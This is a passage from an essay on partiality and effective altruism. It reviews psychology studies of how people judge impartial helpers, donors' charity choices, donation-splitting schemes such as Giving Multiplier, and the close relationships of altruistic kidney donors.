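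Singer replied in October that work on AI safety had prompted the attack. He also rejected the charge, from a memo circulating in the White House, that the movement was "putting shrimp over families". Some effective altruists pay for less painful ways of killing farmed shrimp. Singer pointed out that donors had sent $1.4 billion to charities through GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid.

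Neither side said much about how far an American should favour Americans, and the dispute over AI doesn't depend on it. An American who cared only about other Americans would still want to slow AI down if she thought it might kill them. If she thought the danger was a hoax, she would have no reason to slow it down, however much she cared about foreigners.

### What fellow citizens need from one another

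Vance said that he was speaking both as an American leader and as a citizen. The case for favouring fellow citizens is stronger for a leader. Officials collect taxes from particular people and answer to them, so they have duties to those people much as a nurse has duties to her own patients. Robert Goodin's idea of shared-out duties explains these duties without appealing to love, and it leaves a rich government with some responsibility for people whose own government can't look after them.

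A citizen deciding where to donate her own money has taken on no such office. She could argue that fellow citizenship matters in itself, since compatriots make laws together and sit on one another's juries. Many people value it this way, and the blog post's doubts about compatriots don't show that they are wrong. But the relationship also has to need the kind of partiality she wants to defend. Citizenship needs some partiality, because it would mean very little if a state gave its own members no more say in its laws than anybody else, or if nobody was willing to pay for courts and schools that mostly serve people in the same country. Citizens meet that need by voting and paying taxes. To show that they must also favour compatriots when they give to charity, she would need evidence that when some citizens donate abroad, people trust their fellow citizens less or become less willing to pay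 for common schools.

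## What studies show about partial and impartial helpers

Psychologists have studied whether people think less of someone who puts strangers ahead of relatives. This is similar to the worry that gifts abroad weaken a country's schools, but on a smaller scale and easier to test by experiment. The results also bear on Williams's example of the drowning wife, who supposedly wants her husband to save her without stopping to ask whether it is permissible.

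### Whom people want as a friend

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, told paid online participants about Susan, a grandmother who has won $2,000. She can give it to the Against Malaria Foundation or to her grandson, whose car needs fixing. Other participants read about Janet, an engineer who can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. Both groups learned what the woman chose and why, and rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

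Participants expected a woman who helped strangers to be a worse friend (5.05 against 6.10) and a worse wife (4.90 against 6.09) than one who helped her family, but a better president (5.13 against 4.53). They thought the two women equally moral. In three further preregistered studies, participants judged someone who had given an opinion on a moral dilemma, for example that a grandmother should spend $500 on polio vaccinations abroad rather than on her grandson's car. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations. Psychologists usually count 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

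| Study | People who read a family story | Impartial person as a friend | As a spouse | As a political leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 0.87 worse | 0.97 worse | 0.42 better |
| 2 | 461 | 0.50 worse | 0.54 worse | 0.26 better |
| 3 | 235 | 0.39 worse | 0.61 worse | no difference |
| 4 | 227 | 0.58 worse | 0.67 worse | no clear difference |

The results for friends and spouses held in all four studies, and the gap in perceived loyalty was more than one standard deviation in each. In the last study, participants rated the impartial person's motives as more altruistic (5.18 against 4.08) but still thought the partial person would make a better friend. Similarly, the patient in Stocker's hospital example could think Smith a very good man and still want a visitor who came because he liked him.

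The distrust didn't extend to money in the second study, where participants also played a game with the person they were judging. They could send this person up to 30 cents, which the researchers doubled, and the person could then return some of it. Participants sent about 18.5 cents whichever view the person held. But a game between strangers is a poor test of partiality, because a partial player has no more reason than an impartial one to favour the other player.

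The other participants in the later studies read about killing one person to save several. In the second study, they did send less money to a player who approved of this (17 cents versus 20). In all three, they also rated someone who approved worse on most measures, including morality. So ordinary people distinguish between giving strangers equal weight and being willing to harm someone for a greater good, and partialists must make the same distinction to answer McMahan.

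The impartial person in the stories is stricter than most effective altruists. In the second and third studies, the impartial player said that bringing happiness to more people was more important than any duties to the grandson. The last study left out this remark, and the gaps remained. However, participants never read about someone who fixed the car and then gave a tenth of her income to malaria nets.

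*The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 1,378 people on a Chinese survey platform. The first used a dilemma similar to Godwin's fire, in which a firefighter must choose between saving his mother and saving a peace negotiator whose work could save many lives. Participants then played a four-person game in which they could invest in a common project. They invested slightly less when their partner had said the firefighter should save the negotiator (51 tokens out of 100, against 56). The other two experiments used a trust game. Participants sent an impartial partner 4.4 tokens out of 10 and a partial one 6.1 in one experiment, and 5.3 and 6.6 in the other, gaps of about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. They thought the impartial partner was colder but no less competent.

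These results conflict with the null result for money in Everett and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that a mother's life matters much more than a grandson's car, but the studies also used different games and samples from different countries.

*In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017) reports four studies that used both life-or-death and everyday stories. In three of them, participants rated an impartial person as less morally good than a partial one. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, which developed a scale for measuring utilitarian attitudes, explains that participants inferred the impartial person lacked empathy. But people who score high on the scale's items about impartial helping tend to have more empathic concern, so that inference is often wrong.

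Malo's column *La gente considera más moral a quien favorece a los suyos* (July 2026) describes a new preprint with the same main finding, that people consider someone more moral if they favor their own, and connects it with Vance's remarks on the order of love. Malo asks what someone who could sacrifice his best friend to a principle of equality would do to the rest of us. Everett and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people want partners who will help them even when that doesn't do the most good.

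This is sensible to want, but that makes the ratings weak evidence that partiality is right. People can want partial treatment that would be wrong to give, as a defendant might want his brother to be the judge. The ratings are still useful to an impartial thinker like Railton, who can count a reputation for coldness among the bad effects of neglecting one's family.

### What relatives are owed

*What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) begins with Peter Singer, who was giving 40 per cent of his income to effective charities when his mother developed Alzheimer's disease. He spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed, and said that perhaps it was harder than he had thought, "because it is different when it's your mother". The researchers wanted to know how people would have judged him if he had kept giving the money to strangers.

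Researchers ran five registered studies with 193 to 388 Americans in each. In one story, John sees someone moving into an apartment down the hall and helps with the furniture. If the newcomer was the only person who needed help, participants in the first study thought slightly better of John for helping a stranger than for helping a cousin he hadn't seen in years (6.27 against 6.07 out of 7). If both were moving in and he could help only one, they thought worse of him for choosing the stranger (4.91 against 5.35). This preference for helping the cousin when John had to choose was roughly 0.4 standard deviations and appeared in all five studies. The preference for helping the stranger when only one person needed help was about half that size or less. It appeared in only two of the five studies, but also in the pooled data.

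So people seem to admire help that goes beyond duty, and to rate a helper lower if they think he neglected a duty. But participants still rated the John who chose the stranger on the good side of the scale, a full standard deviation above a John who ignored his cousin and played video games. Most donors who pass over a relative's wants to help strangers could also have spent the money on themselves, and these participants would probably think better of them for giving it.

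In the last study, the helper was a professor named Debbie. Two students want to talk to her about graduate school on their only day off, and one is her cousin's daughter. Here participants thought better of Debbie if she met the student she didn't know. People therefore expect impartiality from some helpers because of their jobs, which fits the earlier argument that officials and private citizens have different duties.

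McManus, Mason and Young (2021) compared siblings with cousins as well as relatives with strangers. Participants' views about who owed what to whom matched their guesses about how much two people saw each other better than their guesses about how closely the two were related. This fits Kolodny and Scheffler's view that special obligations come from a shared history, not from genes. It shows that many people share this view, though the view could still be false. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Law, Campbell and Gaesser that people think less of helpers who aid strangers instead of family.

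In a doctoral dissertation, McManus has since raised a doubt about all such findings, because an average can suggest a view that few participants hold. If one participant in five saw a two-point gap between the two Johns and the rest saw none, the average gap would be 0.4, about the size the first study found.

In the furniture stories, both people also have the same need, whereas effective altruists usually ask about unequal needs. Everett and colleagues did ask about unequal needs, and between 79 and 85 per cent of their participants said the grandmother should pay for the car. At GiveWell's estimates, $2,000 spent on nets has about a three in ten chance of saving at least one child. But participants read reasons that included the phrase "more happiness for more people", which hardly describes a child surviving malaria. Few philosophers who defend partiality would say that a car repair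 outweighs such a chance, so either these participants misunderstood the stakes or common opinion favours partiality more than the philosophers who appeal to it do.

### Charity as a matter of taste

Donors may also favour some causes because they think charity is a personal choice, like choosing a restaurant. Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018), in *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, asked 126 people how far various decisions should depend on personal feelings rather than objective measures. On a scale where 7 is the most personal, choosing a charity scored 4.85 and a restaurant 4.74. Only art scored higher, at 5.68, while investments scored 3.74 and medical treatments 3.42.

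In another of their studies, 404 participants read about Mary, who could fund either food for children in Africa or job training for homeless people in her own community. A gift of $100 would feed five children for a month or pay for two hours of training for one person. If Mary felt attached to local causes, participants on average said that she should pay for the training even though the food would do more good.

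A third study asked 401 people to choose how to use $250, with a reliable website rating each option out of 100. Half of those investing the money picked the top-rated stock, but only 32 per cent of those giving it away picked the top-rated charity. Participants didn't doubt the ratings, and thought experts could rate charities more objectively than stocks. The choices were hypothetical, and the ratings ran only from 70 to 100, which makes good and bad charities look much closer than they often are. A follow-up with 403 people used ratings from 0 to 100. More participants then chose the best option, but they still did so less often for charities than for stocks.

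The restaurant comparison is flawed because other people, not the donor, bear the consequences of a bad choice of charity. People notice this when they are responsible for a group. In a British sample of 419, participants who imagined running a medical research centre were more likely to fund its higher-rated departments than those who imagined donating to it. When 227 people judged a man's decision to fund the lowest-rated department, they marked it down by 1.8 points out of 7 if he was the centre's president and by 0.7 if he was a donor. They seemed to think that private donors, unlike officials, were entitled to follow their own preferences.

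*The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, a 2021 review by Caviola, Schubert and Greene, separates what donors want from what they believe. As for beliefs, lay people guess that the best charities are about 1.5 times as effective as typical ones, while experts on global poverty estimate about 100 times. In one survey of 3,000 American donors, a third said they researched the charities they considered, and 9 per cent said they gave based on relative effectiveness.

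These beliefs matter to the argument about love. Suppose a donor counts the good done by her favourite charity as ten times as important as other good. If she thinks another charity is 1.5 times as effective, she will stay with her favourite. If she learns that it is a hundred times as effective, she should switch, even though her attachment hasn't changed. Part of what looks like loyalty to a cause may therefore come from underestimating how much charities differ, though not all of it does, since people who could see the ratings often ignored them.

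Some of the motives in the review are awkward for critics of calculation. In one study it describes, people offered about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 victims, so they were not attending to each person. Donors do, however, think it wrong to support a charity that uses a worse medicine when another treats the same disease with a better one. Like Lim's guide-dog donor, they resist comparing causes more than comparing charities within a cause.

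### Half for the favourite

Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, tested whether donors would support both their favourite charity and one that experts considered highly effective. When people had to choose between the two, only 18 per cent chose the effective charity, according to Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023). When others could also split the gift equally, most did, and the effective charity received 76 per cent more in total.

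If everyone gave the same amount, the effective charity's share rose from 18 to about 32 per cent when donors could split their gifts. More than half of them did so, which accounts for at least 25 of those 32 points, so fewer than 7 per cent of donors can have given it everything. Some people who would otherwise have given it the whole sum must therefore have split their gifts. The effective charity still gained, because many more people who would otherwise have given it nothing now gave it a part.

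In a second study, people found it more appealing to pair a favourite charity with an effective one than with one that the researchers described as popular or in neutral terms, so the donors weren't simply fond of variety. But the experiments don't establish why people like to split their gifts. Some may want both to be loyal and to do a lot of good, in which case giving half to each charity is a reasonable compromise, much like Julia Wise's two budgets. Others may wrongly believe that splitting a gift does more good than giving it all to the best charity, as the 2021 review found many people do.

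In two studies reported in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, participants thought better of someone who divided a donation among all the organisations that asked than of someone who gave it all to one. Whether the donor divided the donation accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings in one study and 11 per cent in the other.

Caviola and Greene then offered to add money to each gift, at a higher rate the more of it went to the effective charity, and effective giving rose by a further 55 per cent. About a third of donors were willing to pay for other people's matches. The researchers used these results to build a donation website, Giving Multiplier, which raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months. As of October 2024, the site added between 9 and 90 per cent to a gift if at least a tenth of it went to a charity on its list, according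 to EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier*.

The total raised doesn't show how much the site achieved, because the matching money might have gone to effective charities anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor gives $50 to a hospice and $50 to nets, and that the site adds $20, which it divides equally. The $20 would otherwise have bought nets. If the donor would have given the whole $100 to the hospice, nets gain $50 + $10 − $20 = $40. If she would have split her gift anyway, they lose $10. With a share *p* of donors of the first kind, nets come out ahead if

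40 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*),

which means if *p* is more than one in five. Given how few participants chose the effective charity when they couldn't split, this seems likely.

*Giving Multiplier after 14 months* explains that the site works with people's preferences because brief arguments have little or no effect on most of them. That is discouraging for Pummer, who hoped to persuade a bereaved woman that her fiancé's death gave her no special reason to support cancer research. If she used the site, she could give half of her donation to cancer research in his honour and spend the rest on bed nets, without anyone having to tell her she was wrong. Someone who thinks she owes the whole sum to the children who need nets will still object to the half that goes to cancer research.

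### Kidney donors and the people closest to them

The stories about Susan and John show what people expect of an impartial friend. Researchers have studied what such friends are actually like by looking at people who gave a kidney to a stranger. In one study, Kruti Vekaria and the psychologist Abigail Marsh compared 21 of these donors with 39 other people (Georgetown University, 2017). Most people will give up much less money for a stranger than for a friend, but the donors valued strangers' welfare nearly as much as that of family or close friends.

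*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* extended the test to other groups, with 275 people in the main analysis. Liver donors, humanitarian aid workers and two kinds of kidney donor all showed a smaller drop in generosity towards distant people than ordinary people did. Heroic rescuers showed the same tendency, but the difference could be due to chance. Amormino's *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people. The donors were more likely to endorse impartial helping, as utilitarians do, but no more willing to harm one person for the sake of others, which utilitarianism can also require.

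The most direct evidence on love comes from Amormino, Kagel and colleagues (2024), in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*. They recruited 59 kidney donors and 71 other people, each with the friend, partner or relative closest to them. Participants named people they knew at various social distances and then divided money among them, choosing, for example, between $145 for their closest person and $150 shared equally between that person and a distant acquaintance. The researchers paid out a tenth of the sum from one randomly chosen decision, so sharing with an acquaintance could cost a husband or best friend a few dollars.

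The donors were more willing to take money from someone close to share it, and gave more to the more distant person in 26 of 28 comparisons. Yet the people closest to them reported about as much affection as the people closest to the other participants. Their average was 0.29 points lower on a scale from −4 to 4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 lower to 0.07 higher. On a second scale, which covered things like help, intimacy and reliability, the difference was 0.23 points out of 8 and could also easily be due to chance. The study therefore rules out a large loss of affection but not a small one. *Does impartial altruism come at the cost of close relationships?*, a summary by the researchers, goes too far in concluding that impartial altruism doesn't harm close relationships in the real world.

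The donors' closest people were also unusually generous to strangers. This may explain why they didn't mind, since people who hold impartial views are less likely to think an impartial person would make a bad friend. An impartial man may have a happy marriage because he married someone who agrees with him. That wouldn't reassure Linda, who didn't ask about Juan's moral theory before she fell in love with him.

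The sample was also unlikely to include relationships that had failed, such as a marriage that ended over the donation, because the researchers asked each donor to name the person closest to them now. Donating a kidney also differs from the sacrifices that trouble critics of effective altruism. It involves an operation and a recovery, while Alterman spent years working twelve hours a day and not calling his mother.

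Studies of ordinary people with impartial views have similar findings. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, surveyed 1,716 Americans in three registered studies. Those who believed in impartial helping thought people owed more care to distant others than most participants did, but no less to those close to them. Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, describes a similar study of politics, which found that people on the left extend their concern further than conservatives do but still put friends and family first.

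*Impartial Beneficence Trade-Offs* (Ragelis, 2026) reports two large British studies of whom people would help when they can't help everyone. People with impartial views were more willing to help a stranger instead of a friend if the stranger's need was greater. This is compatible with the American results, because someone can care as much about a friend as anybody does and still help the stranger first. The mother who took the pill would have scored very high on a questionnaire about how much she loved her son. Williams's defenders object that he would have come second when the boats capsized, and no measure of affection can settle whether that was wrong.

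Researchers could learn more about the ordinary demands of effective altruism by following couples, starting before one partner pledges a tenth of their income. They would need to interview partners who leave as well as those who stay.
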